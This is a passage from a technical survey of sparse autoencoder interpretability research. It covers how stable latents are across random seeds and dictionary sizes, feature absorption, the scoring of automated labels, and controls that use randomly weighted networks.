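The second step is too strong, because an autoencoder can miss natural units. Suppose a network has 20 equally rare features and an autoencoder has room for 10 of them. Two runs that each learn 10 at random will share five on average, even though all 20 are real. Two runs can also describe the same structure differently. If four latents act as coordinates for a circle of hues, a second run could learn a rotated set of four axes and reconstruct the circle equally well.

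Latents can also recur without being natural. Two runs with the same text, loss function and encoder will tend to learn any latent that these cause. In the feature hedging experiment, a single latent had the lowest error when it mixed two correlated features, so every run that trained well would learn the same mixture. Recurrence shows only that something the runs shared produced the latent, so runs that differ in more ways provide better evidence that a latent is natural.

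### Autoencoders that differ only in their random seed

The random seed determines an autoencoder's starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents each on a layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changed only the seed. Latents have no fixed order, so they had to work out which ones corresponded:

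1. Compute the cosine similarity between every decoder direction in one dictionary and every decoder direction in the other.
2. Use the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity.
3. Do the same with the encoder vectors.
4. Count a latent as shared if both pairings give it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

Only 42% of latents met this standard. For Llama 3 8B, with 131,072 latents, the figure was 30%.

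A cosine similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, which is much closer than chance but still allows "shared" latents to differ considerably. The exact cut-off matters less than it might because most pairs were clearly similar or clearly dissimilar.

Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more autoencoders. About 35% of a typical autoencoder's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of recurring in each new run, only about 1% would be missing from all eight. Some latents therefore recur reliably and others almost never do.

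Latents that don't recur can still have good labels. One was described as "abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", and this description predicted its firing well, with a score of 0.865 out of 1. The latent it was matched with in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10 and responded to fragments of longer words. This seems to fit the idea that dictionaries have limited room, since the first concept is coherent but rare. A researcher who trains only one autoencoder will therefore miss some interpretable latents.

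The overlap fell as dictionaries grew and as more latents could fire at once. It rose with longer training and was higher for ReLU autoencoders with a sparsity penalty than for TopK ones.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. For each latent in one run, they counted how many other runs contained a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a latent reappeared in 75% of the other runs. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but the model and dictionary size were different, and the matching rule ignored the encoder.

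They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. The proportions depended on the type of autoencoder:

| Autoencoder | Average active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
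| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

GPT-2 was the same each time, so its own units cannot explain why 81% of latents were stable in one design and 52% in another. The most stable design also had the worst reconstruction. An autoencoder could be very stable because it learns only the most common features.

Recurrence depends on what the network has learned, though. When Gerasimov and colleagues used a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply. Automatically written labels could still score well on that network, so testing for recurrence detects a failure that scoring labels does not.

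### What unstable latents have in common

Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. The labels of unstable latents more often described spelling, punctuation or capital letters. Removing a random group of stable latents damaged the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an apparently opposite result for the most important latents. In GPT-2, 47 of the top 50 failed to recur across training runs. The two results are compatible because an average over thousands of latents can hide what happens to 50. The study traces the problem to a single direction that dominates the variation in some models' activation vectors. Latents that pointed partly along this direction almost never recurred. Removing it from the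 autoencoder's input made between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 recur, depending on the model. At least some of the instability therefore comes from how an autoencoder handles one unusually large component.

Other unstable latents may describe the same space in different ways. Gerasimov and colleagues took the directions that best summarised the unstable latents in one run and found that these directions also summarised the unstable latents in other runs well. To see how this could happen, they created artificial data in 32 dimensions with 100 features, 20 of which lay in one plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 features almost perfectly every time. The features in the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing, because many sets of directions can describe the same plane.

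This is a clear example of natural structure that produces unstable latents, but how much of the instability in GPT-2 it explains is uncertain. The unstable latents in GPT-2 effectively occupied about 60% of the layer's 768 dimensions, far more than the two dimensions of a plane. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable latent arises this way.

Latents with matching directions may also affect the model's output differently. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) proposes removing a latent and its counterpart from another training run, one at a time, and comparing how the output changes. In the vision model DINOv2, more pairs passed this test at layer 11 than at layer 6.

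### Stitching dictionaries of different sizes

Comparing dictionaries of different sizes is a more demanding test. Bricken and colleagues found that a single latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into three in a larger dictionary: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ordinary text. This is called feature splitting. But a larger dictionary might also contain latents for things that no latent in the smaller one represented.

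Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, separated these cases with a method called stitching. An autoencoder's reconstruction is a sum of contributions from its latents, so a researcher can take latent $j$ from the larger autoencoder and add its contribution to the smaller one's reconstruction:

$$\hat{x}_{\text{new}} = \hat{x}_{\text{small}} + f_j(x)\,d_j.$$

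(The full method also averages the two autoencoders' offsets.) If adding the latent lowers the error, it contributes information that the smaller autoencoder lacked, and Leask and colleagues call it novel. If the error rises, the smaller autoencoder already represented that information and the sum counts it twice, so they call it a reconstruction latent. For example, if the correct value along some direction is 1 and the smaller autoencoder already supplies 0.9, adding another 0.9 raises the squared error from 0.01 to 0.64.

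Bussmann and Leask had first tried this in a blog post, using GPT-2 dictionaries with 768 and 1,536 latents. They compared each latent in the larger dictionary with its closest match in the smaller one:

| Highest cosine similarity | Lowered the error | Raised the error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or less | 628 | 29 |
| More than 0.7 | 281 | 598 |

Nearly all the latents without a close match added information. One of them fired on the phrase "make sure", and its closest match, which fired on words such as "suggest" and "note", had a cosine similarity of only 0.35. Adding all 657 latents without a close match reduced the smaller autoencoder's error by almost 10%. The cut-off is less reliable for latents with a close match, because almost a third of them also lowered the error. Bussmann and Leask call their cut-off of 0.7 somewhat arbitrary.

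Reconstruction latents can replace their counterparts in the smaller dictionary, but they can't simply be added alongside them. Leask and colleagues linked latents with similar decoder directions and swapped each linked group as a whole. By adding novel latents and then swapping groups, they moved step by step from a dictionary of 768 latents to one of 12,288.

Some latents in the larger dictionaries each resembled several latents in the smaller ones, which ordinary splitting does not explain. They may be combinations, like the "green triangle" latents in the toy models. With three colours and three shapes, a small dictionary can use six latents, one for each colour and each shape, so two are active for a blue square. A larger dictionary can use nine, one for each combination, so only one is active at a time. This makes it sparser but adds no new information.

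### Meta-SAEs and the Einstein latent

To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first. The result, a meta-SAE, approximates each decoder direction as a sum of a few meta-latent directions $m_j$:

$$d_i \approx b + \sum_j g_{ij}\,m_j,$$

where most of the weights $g_{ij}$ are zero. They used a GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 latents and learned 2,304 meta-latents, of which about four were active for each latent.

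A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. Leask and colleagues tested whether such lists were informative by giving them to a language model and asking which of five latents each list described. The model chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of similar size, which supports the idea that large dictionaries combine the latents of smaller ones.

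However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. The unexplained variance may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. The method also decomposes only the direction that a latent adds to the reconstruction, so it doesn't show when the latent fires or what later layers do with it.

The Einstein latent would be a conjunction, not a disjunction, even if it could be completely decomposed, because Einstein was a scientist *and* German *and* famous. Passages about Einstein have more in common with each other than passages about scientists in general do. Water consists of hydrogen and oxygen but is still a natural kind, so being indivisible is a stronger requirement than being natural.

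### Which requirements for canonical units fail

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is complete, atomic and unique. Their results and those on random seeds count against each requirement in a different way:

- **Complete:** the set contains every feature. The smaller dictionaries fail, because larger ones contain novel latents. Reconstruction error was still falling at 98,304 latents, the largest size they trained for GPT-2.
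- **Atomic:** no unit divides into smaller ones. Many latents in the large dictionary fail if the meta-latents are genuine parts.
- **Unique:** there is only one such set. Dictionaries vary with both size and random seed.

A larger dictionary helps with completeness but seems to make atomicity worse. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size gives a canonical dictionary and recommend choosing a size to suit the task. They are uncertain whether canonical units exist at all. Their results show that these autoencoders did not find such units in GPT-2, but the model could still have them.

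Peng and colleagues provide the main contrary evidence. Their theory predicts that larger dictionaries should retain the most common features of smaller ones, and that a broad feature that splits should eventually return. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of decoder directions in the 4,096-latent dictionaries had a match in every larger dictionary.

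One of their examples concerns inputs that start with the letter "a". The table gives the share of inputs on which the best single latent for "a" fired:

| Dictionary size | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At the middle size, separate latents had taken over most of "ab", "ap" and "as". At the largest size, the dictionary had both the specific latents and a general one. The dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues let more latents fire at once in the smaller dictionaries, so they suspect that splitting mainly results from too strict a limit on how many latents can fire at once.

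That could also explain some of Leask and colleagues' results. Their GPT-2 dictionaries grew 128-fold, but the average number of active latents stayed between 35 and 44. Peng and colleagues raised the number from 32 to 128 as their dictionaries grew. A tight limit on active latents favors a single latent for "blue square" over separate latents for "blue" and "square". But nobody has shown that relaxing the limit would restore atomic latents in GPT-2, and embedding models may behave differently.

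*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) argues more generally that dictionary learning inevitably splits hierarchies. If so, splitting is weak evidence about whether the network itself has a general feature.

Peng and colleagues also compared dictionaries trained on different texts, which removes one reason runs with different seeds might match, their shared training text. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched. For principal components, the directions along which the data vary most, usually about 1% matched and never more than 15%. Matches across different texts are better evidence for natural units than matches on the same text, although different texts can still contain the same correlations.

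A disjunctive latent could also be stable across training runs. In one of Peng and colleagues' smaller dictionaries, a single latent responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers toy franchise, which had separate latents in the largest dictionary. Peng and colleagues suggest that the smaller dictionary merged the three because they were correlated in the training data. If so, the same correlation could lead another run on the same data to merge them too.

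### Sets of active latents

Even with a fixed dictionary, the description of one object can change a great deal between sentences. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, compared sentences such as "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel". A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so they expected the second sentence to keep the latents for the shovel and add some for yellow. If $S_0$ is the set of latents active on the noun without adjectives and $S_k$ is the set after adding $k$ adjectives, the share lost is

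$$\frac{|S_0 \setminus S_k|}{|S_0|}.$$

Across 200 nouns with up to five adjectives each, the typical loss was between 20% and 60%. It rose with the number of adjectives and often with the depth of the layer. The pattern was similar in models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. (TopK autoencoders can't pass this test, because a new latent can fire only if another stops.)

Bolik and colleagues considered several explanations for the lost latents. Many of these (about 60% in the middle layers) had been active at an earlier layer, so the model may already have used that information. Interference between overlapping directions seemed too weak to explain the rest. Specific latents could have taken over from general ones, but autoencoders designed to prevent this still lost latents at similar rates.

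Some losses may be correct. "Shovel" comes directly after "a" in the first sentence but not in the second, so a latent that detects a noun directly after an article should switch off. We should expect no losses only if every active latent describes the object and not its position or grammar. But a loss of up to 60% is a problem for anyone who treats the active set as a list of an object's properties. The latents for a shovel may each be natural and still not form a stable description of one.

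### Methods that make dictionaries more stable

Later methods have made dictionaries more consistent across seeds. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in a position paper that researchers should routinely measure feature consistency. They report an average correlation of 0.80 between matched latents for TopK autoencoders on language model activations, so the low overlap that Paulo and Belrose found is not inevitable.

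In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) blame part of the inconsistency on the encoder, which selects the active latents in a single step. Their method, ConSDL, removes the encoder. For each activation vector, it searches for the best combination of latents over 30 rounds, adjusts their strengths over at least five more, and then updates the decoder. It also penalises latents that fire together and have similar directions.

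ConSDL was tested on two vision models and two language models. Between training runs with different random seeds, matched decoder directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.84, and matched activations had an average correlation of 0.78. Six other designs averaged about 0.71 and 0.57 on the same measures. ConSDL's improvement over the best alternative was smaller, at 1.9% for directions and 13.3% for activations.

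With the largest dictionaries on Pythia-160M, training with this method took about ten times as long per token as training a TopK autoencoder, and finding the active latents afterwards took about 22 times as long. Choi and colleagues tested only small models, so it is unknown whether it works as well on large ones.

Near-duplicate latents can also inflate a consistency score. In a vision model, ConSDL scored 0.85 for directions without its penalty on similar directions, and 0.78 with it. But almost half of the 12,288 latents learned without the penalty were near-duplicates of others, and the higher score fell when Choi and colleagues removed them.

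A method that finds the same features across seeds may still find different ones when the dictionary size changes. One ConSDL latent for golden retrievers corresponded to six latents in a dictionary four times as large, which represented features such as fur, tails and muzzles. ReLU and TopK autoencoders kept nearly the same retriever latent at both sizes. Choi and colleagues present the extra detail as an advantage, and they may be right, but it means that the most reproducible method still doesn't give one fixed list of features.

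In artificial data with known true features, more consistent dictionaries were also more accurate, with a correlation of 0.90 for directions. This supports using consistency as a guide to accuracy when the true features are unknown. But the artificial data were sparse sums of fixed directions, so the correlation may not hold for networks organised in some other way.

Gerasimov and colleagues took a simpler approach. They pooled latents from several runs, removed duplicates, kept those most likely to recur and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It was more stable than an ordinary dictionary and explained nearly as much variance. The method requires training many autoencoders to obtain one.

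### Granularity as a choice

One reply to Leask and colleagues is that two descriptions at different levels of detail can both be accurate, as when a biologist sorts animals by genus or by species. Similarly, a small dictionary might have one latent for birds where a larger one has latents for robins and penguins. If both dictionaries are accurate, the number of latents determines only how finely we describe the network.

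This explains splitting well when the narrower latents fit neatly inside the broader one. A reader of Bussmann and Leask's post proposed checking this by looking at how often the narrower latents fire together. If they rarely do, they are alternatives, like species. If they often fire together in varying proportions, they are more like red, green and blue, which define a space of colours and are not kinds of colour.

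Level of detail is a weaker explanation for differences between dictionaries trained with different random seeds, because those dictionaries have the same number of latents. It could still explain some differences, since one run might divide birds finely and another might divide beetles finely. But it can't explain why two runs use different axes for the same plane, because neither set of axes is more detailed.

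It also leaves open which level to use. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose choosing the dictionary that gives the shortest description of the activation vectors, an approach they call MDL-SAE, for minimal description length. Imagine sending an activation vector to a friend who already has the decoder. You need to say which latents are active and how strongly. If $L_0$ latents out of $D$ are active and each strength takes $B$ bits, the message takes at most about

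$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

bits. A typical GPT-2 autoencoder with 65 active latents out of 25,000 and 7 bits per strength needs about 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 original numbers at the same precision takes 5,376. At the other extreme, a dictionary with a separate latent for every possible 128-token passage would have only one active at a time, but specifying which one would bring the message to about 2,006 bits. (Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993, apparently because they multiplied the two terms in the bracket instead of adding them.) The shortest description is therefore sparse, but not as sparse as possible.

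The criterion gave sensible results on handwritten digits. Among dictionaries with equal reconstruction error, the narrowest learned small fragments and the widest learned something close to whole digits. The dictionary with the shortest description learned pen strokes that several digits share.

It can also limit unnecessary splitting. Suppose A and B each occur in 10% of inputs. A dictionary can have one latent for each, or three latents for "only A", "only B" and "both". The second option always has fewer active latents on average, so a sparsity penalty favours it. Description length depends on how often A and B occur together. If we count only the bits needed to say which latents are active, the averages per input are:

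| Inputs with both A and B | Two latents | Three latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.938 bits | 0.954 bits |
| 8% | 0.938 bits | 0.685 bits |

For hierarchies, the shortest description keeps both levels, first specifying whether an animal is present and only then whether it is a bird. This fits the comparison with genus and species better than choosing one level for everything.

The criterion can help researchers choose a level of detail only after they decide how much error to accept, and that decision can affect whether it favours a disjunction. If Socrates and Los Angeles each occur in 1% of inputs and never together, separate latents need 0.162 bits per input and a merged latent needs 0.141. A strict limit on error would rule out the merged latent, because it couldn't reconstruct both topics accurately, but a looser limit might not. The result also depends on the texts, since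 the table favours a latent for "both" whenever A and B occur together often enough, regardless of how the network uses them. Finding the shortest description requires training many autoencoders, and Ayonrinde and colleagues carried out the full search only on images of digits.

Description length is therefore a better reply to the objection about dictionary size than to the one about random seeds. When every hue is equally common, rotating the axes that describe the circle of hues doesn't change the length of the description, so description length can't determine which axes are correct. It also measures how briefly a person could describe the activation vectors, and the network's later layers may not divide those vectors the same way.

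## Whether the inputs that activate a feature belong together

Retraining can show that a latent recurs, but finding out whether the passages that activate it have anything in common requires reading them. There are too many latents to check by hand, so researchers leave most of the reading to language models. The evidence therefore depends on how those models label latents and how researchers test the labels.

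### How automated interpretation works

OpenAI researchers introduced the standard method for describing neurons in 2023, and others later applied it to latents. A language model first writes a label based on the passages that activate the neuron or latent most strongly. As Zhang and Wang explain, a language model then tests the label by using only that label to predict how strongly the neuron or latent will fire on each token of other passages, on a scale from 0 to 10. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

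When OpenAI applied this to all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, only about 1,000 scored 0.8 or more.

Predicting a value for every token is expensive, so the research group EleutherAI replaced this test with yes-or-no questions. In detection, a model reads a passage and decides whether the latent fires anywhere in it. In fuzzing, the model reads a passage with some tokens highlighted and decides whether the latent fires on those tokens. These changes, along with the use of open-weight models, cut the cost of interpreting 1.5 million latents from about $200,000 to about $1,300. EleutherAI also began writing labels from passages at all activation strengths, because labels based only on the strongest activations were too narrow.

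### How a label can miss a second group

Suppose a latent fires on 1,000 passages in a large sample of text. Of these, 700 are about volcanoes and activate it with strengths between 4 and 10, and 300 are about tax law and activate it with strengths between 1 and 3. The 20 strongest passages are all about volcanoes, so the label will be "volcanoes". How well this label scores on detection depends on the test passages:

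| Test passages | "Volcanoes" | "Volcanoes or tax law" |
|---|---|---|
| 50 of the strongest, and 50 on which the latent is silent | 100% correct | 100% correct |
| 50 drawn at random from all 1,000, and 50 on which it is silent | About 85% correct | 100% correct |

(This assumes that the silent passages are about neither topic.)

Even in the fairer test, the incomplete label scores 85%, which looks like a good description with a few errors. The complete label gets a perfect score, although the latent is as disjunctive as before. Zhang and Wang see this as a general problem with automated interpretation. The score measures whether a description conveys what activates a latent, but not how many concepts the description contains.

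A random test set would probably contain no passages that activate a rare latent, so any label would seem perfect if the judge always predicted that the latent would not activate.

Labels can also be wrong about the group of inputs they do describe. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two examples from Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of latents, in which the latent was more specific than its label. One label mentioned web development, but the latent responded to the programming language Dart, so texts written to fit the label did not activate it at all. Another label mentioned third-person singular verbs, but the latent responded to the word "Hates" in film titles.

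Some newer methods look for several groups from the start. *SAGE* (2025) proposes multiple explanations for each latent, then tests and refines them against the latent's activations. *Circuit Insights* (2025) sorts a latent's activating passages into five clusters and labels each one. But it draws them only from the strongest 1% of activations, so in the example above, all five clusters would be about volcanoes. It also makes five clusters regardless of how many concepts the passages contain.

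### Extra inputs and missing inputs

A latent can fail to match its label by firing on inputs outside the concept or by not firing on inputs inside it. If the "volcanoes" latent also fires on tax law, an accurate description needs an "or". If it doesn't fire on underwater volcanoes, the description needs an "except". Either addition can make the property described less natural.

Researchers can find the extra inputs by reading more of the passages that activate the latent, but not the missing ones, because those passages don't activate it. Scores can also hide missing inputs. Zhang and Wang report that later OpenAI researchers found that the original correlation score favoured overly broad labels. A latent that fires only on "don't stop" and "can't stop" could get a high score with the label "stop", even though it does not fire on most uses of the word.

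### Measuring how often latents fail to fire

To look for missing inputs, a researcher needs new passages that ought to activate the latent. Writing them from a label would mix up two problems, since the latent might stay silent because it is unreliable or because the label is wrong. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, avoided this by not using labels at all:

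1. They collected 15 short passages that activated a latent, ten of them the strongest available and the other five chosen with a preference for strong activations.
2. They showed these passages to GPT-4.1-mini, a language model from OpenAI, and asked for ten new texts of the same kind.
3. They ran the new texts through the original network and counted how many activated the latent. This share is the latent's sensitivity.

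They applied the method to an autoencoder with about a million latents, trained on Gemma-2-2B. Most latents scored well. But among 1,347 latents whose labels scored at least 0.9 on automated interpretation, 82 (about 6%) fired on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer.

To check whether GPT-4.1-mini had simply written bad examples, Tian and colleagues asked people to compare texts with a latent's real activating passages, without telling them where each text came from. The annotators rated 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from the real passages. They gave the same rating to 83% of other real passages.

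Average sensitivity also fell as autoencoders grew, from between 0.92 and 0.94 in those with about 65,000 latents to between 0.85 and 0.87 in those with a million. Tian and colleagues found the same trend in smaller autoencoders of seven designs.

The 6% figure may not apply to latents in general. For each latent, the researchers needed at least 15 examples from 2 million tokens, and most of these examples had to keep activating the latent after being cut to about 20 tokens. Only 2,061 of the 10,000 latents they sampled met both conditions, so the study provides little evidence about latents that are rare or depend on a long context.

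People also judge similarity by what they notice. If every example for the "coff" latent mentioned coffee, a language model might write new texts about espresso, which would not activate the latent. The latent's measured sensitivity would then be low because readers had misidentified the pattern, even if the latent responded reliably to "coff".

A disjunctive latent can also have perfect sensitivity. If half the examples were about Socrates and half about Los Angeles, the new texts would be about one or the other, and the latent could fire on all of them. The test detects inputs that should activate the latent but don't, but it doesn't show whether the inputs that do activate it belong together.

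### Why a "starts with L" latent can be silent on "lion"

Some of these silences have a known cause. Suppose a layer represents "starts with L" with the direction $\ell$ and "lion" with the direction $n$, where both have length one and are perpendicular. The activation vector for an ordinary L word, such as "lemon", is $\ell$ (ignoring everything else about the word). The vector for "lion" is $\ell + n$. Two different pairs of latents can reconstruct both vectors exactly:

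| | Separate latents | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| The L latent fires on | Every L word | Every L word except "lion" |
| The L latent's decoder direction | $\ell$ | $\ell$ |
| The lion latent's decoder direction | $n$ | $(\ell + n)/\sqrt{2}$ |
| Total activation on "lemon" | 1 | 1 |
| Total activation on "lion" | $1 + 1 = 2$ | $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ |

Under absorption, the lion latent supplies the L direction as well, so the L latent no longer needs to fire. Its encoder can arrange this with the weights $\ell - n$, because

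$$(\ell - n) \cdot (\ell + n) = 1 - 1 = 0.$$

Reconstruction is perfect either way, but absorption needs less total activation, so the sparsity penalty favours it. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this effect and proved that it lowers the training loss when a specific feature occurs only together with a more general one. (Their proof lets the decoder directions grow longer, so the total for "lion" falls from 2 to 1. The conclusion also holds with the fixed lengths used here.)

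The label "starts with L" would fit nearly everything that activates this latent, but the true description is "starts with L and is not 'lion'". A real dictionary has latents for many specific words, so the description might need a long list of exceptions. Chanin and colleagues call such latents gerrymandered, after electoral districts drawn to include some streets and leave out others. As with grue, the observed cases are a poor basis for predicting the next one. After seeing the latent fire on "lemon", "ladder" and "lamp", we would wrongly expect it to fire on "lion".

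A convexity test wouldn't reveal the problem, because the latent fires where $(\ell - n) \cdot x > 0$, which is a half-space and therefore convex.

In this example, the exception comes from the autoencoder and not from the network, which represents the L in "lion" just as it does in "lemon". Chanin and colleagues found evidence of the same thing in layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B. One latent there seemed to detect words starting with S, but it did not fire on "short", even though the model could give that word's first letter. A latent for the word "short" fired instead. Its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S direction, but the latent fired about five times as strongly as the S latent would have, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction.

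Switching off the "short" latent sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct letter, but had no significant effect if the S component had first been removed from that latent's direction. The model was therefore still using the S direction to spell "short", and the autoencoder had put that direction in the "short" latent rather than the one for S.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds trained on Gemma-2-2B. It was more common in wider dictionaries and in those with fewer active latents. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases in which the general latent does not fire at all and one other latent has by far the largest effect. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, reports that the general latent often still fires weakly.

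Ordinary feature splitting doesn't create this difficulty, because each latent can be labeled without an exception. For example, one autoencoder in the study had a latent for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". Together they cover all words starting with that letter.

### Scoring the latents that carry the most activation

If a few gerrymandered or disjunctive latents fire often and strongly, they can distort an explanation more than thousands of rare ones. Zhang and Wang designed a benchmark to take this into account. They start from the idea that an autoencoder should give researchers a set of atomic interpretable units, each of which can serve as a basic term in an explanation. They derive five criteria from this:

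- **Non-redundancy:** no two latents represent the same concept.
- **Completeness:** the latents cover all the relevant concepts.
- **Monosemanticity:** no latent mixes unrelated concepts.
- **No dead units:** every latent is in use.
- **Per-input sparsity:** few enough latents fire at once for a person to follow the explanation.

A dictionary in which a thousand latents fired on every token could meet the other four criteria and still be useless to a reader. Zhang and Wang note that their criteria are necessary but not sufficient for causal explanations, which also depend on how later layers use the latents.

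To measure how much a latent contributes, they calculate its dominance, the average over all inputs of its share of the total activation:

$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{f_i(x)}{\sum_j f_j(x)}.$$

In a typical autoencoder, the ten latents that fired most often supplied 7.8% of the activation, even though the dictionaries contained thousands of latents.

Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation (DAME) tests monosemanticity by sampling equally from four groups of latents ranked by dominance. For each latent, a language model reads 20 strongly activating passages and writes a label of at most 15 words. A judge then tries to rank three new passages by how strongly they activate the latent, using only the label. The score is the share of rankings that are exactly right, and guessing would score about 17%.

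Researchers can report the four groups separately or combine the scores, weighting each latent by its dominance. For example, suppose one latent supplies 60% of the activation and scores 0.4, while four others supply 10% each and score 0.7. The plain average is 0.64, but the weighted one is

$$0.6 \times 0.4 + 4 \times (0.1 \times 0.7) = 0.52.$$

Across more than 600 autoencoders, the most dominant quarter of latents scored 61.8% on average, compared with 64.1% for the rest. The gap was larger in some designs, at about 5 points for TopK, but was not significant for JumpReLU or Gated autoencoders. Zhang and Wang suspect that too many latents fire in these two designs for dominance to mean much. In artificial data with known concepts, where no language model had to judge the results, the most dominant latents were significantly less monosemantic in 71 of 105 autoencoders.

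Dominant latents also typically had about 1.6 times as many near-duplicates as the average latent. A near-duplicate is a latent whose decoder direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with another latent's. Near-duplicates don't necessarily fire on the same inputs. In an autoencoder trained on Pythia-160M, one latent fired on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". They fired together only seven times in the sample, but added similar directions and had similar effects on the model's output. Each latent's inputs belong together, but the latents' similar directions suggest that the autoencoder may have divided one unit of the network between them.

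The difference of 2.3 points is too small to show that dominant latents are generally disjunctive. A latent may also score badly because 15 words are too few to describe it or because its activation strengths are hard to predict. Some disjunctions could still score well, since "mentions of Socrates or Los Angeles" is well under the 15-word limit. A weak second group could even raise the score. If a latent labeled "volcanoes" also activates weakly on passages about tax law, a judge using that label would correctly rank those passages last.

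### Autoencoders trained on random networks

If interpretable latents reveal what a network has learned, a network that has learned nothing should have few of them. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers of similar size, trained autoencoders on the resulting activation vectors, and scored 100 latents from each autoencoder by fuzzing. They also tested versions that kept the trained word embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input) and models as they were before training.

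The scores were often close to those for the trained models, especially in the larger networks. But the scores fell almost to chance when a trained model received a new random vector each time a token appeared.

A latent can detect the word "harbour" without the network having learned anything about harbours, because even a random network turns the same word into similar activation vectors each time. The label "the word 'harbour'" would then predict the latent's firing very well. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. Latents in random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every layer, while those in trained networks responded to a wider range in later layers, where we would expect more abstract concepts.

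The inputs that activate a latent for "harbour" in a random network clearly belong together, so the latent isn't disjunctive. But they belong together because of the text, not because of anything the network has learned. Coherent inputs are therefore weak evidence that a latent is a natural unit of a trained network, particularly if they all contain the same word. A label's score is more informative when compared with scores from a random version of the same network, and Heap and colleagues recommend making this comparison routinely. They conclude only that a high average score doesn't show that autoencoders have found learned features in a trained model, not that autoencoders fail to find them.

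Randomising the autoencoder instead of the network gives a similar result. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) froze parts of autoencoders at random values and trained the rest. With the encoder frozen, random directions determined when latents fired, yet about 30% of the latents had labels that scored above 0.7. Some random divisions of activation space therefore group together inputs that a language model can describe well.

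### Latents that fire on much of the text

Dense latents, at the other extreme, fire on more than 10% of tokens. Their inputs seem to have so little in common that some researchers have treated these latents as errors and changed the training loss to remove them. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* that these latents can be meaningful.

For their first argument, Sun and colleagues took an autoencoder for layer 25 of Gemma-2-2B, removed the directions of its dense latents from the activation vectors, and trained a new autoencoder on what remained. The new autoencoder learned very few dense latents. Removing the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents did not have this effect. Dense latents therefore reflect something in the network's activation vectors and not just a fault in training. But the result concerns the whole space these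 latents span, and they acknowledge that the latents may divide this space along different axes from those the network uses.

Many dense latents also come in pairs that point in almost opposite directions. A latent's activation can't be negative, so an autoencoder needs two latents to represent a scale with both positive and negative values. For example, one might fire near the start of a text and the other near the end. Each would represent half of a simple scale, even if the passages that activate it looked like a random selection.

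Sun and colleagues identified several kinds of dense latents in Gemma-2-2B:

| Kind | What it tracks |
|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text |
| Meaningful word | Whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb |
| Context-binding | The current topic or main idea |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the token the model may produce next |
| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on which token comes next, some of which adjust the model's certainty |
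| Principal component | The direction in which activation vectors vary most |

For several of these, reading the activating passages is a poor way to find out what they have in common. An alphabet latent for R might fire after "the colour", "a bouquet of" and "turn", which share nothing obvious except that the next word could begin with R ("red", "roses" and "right").

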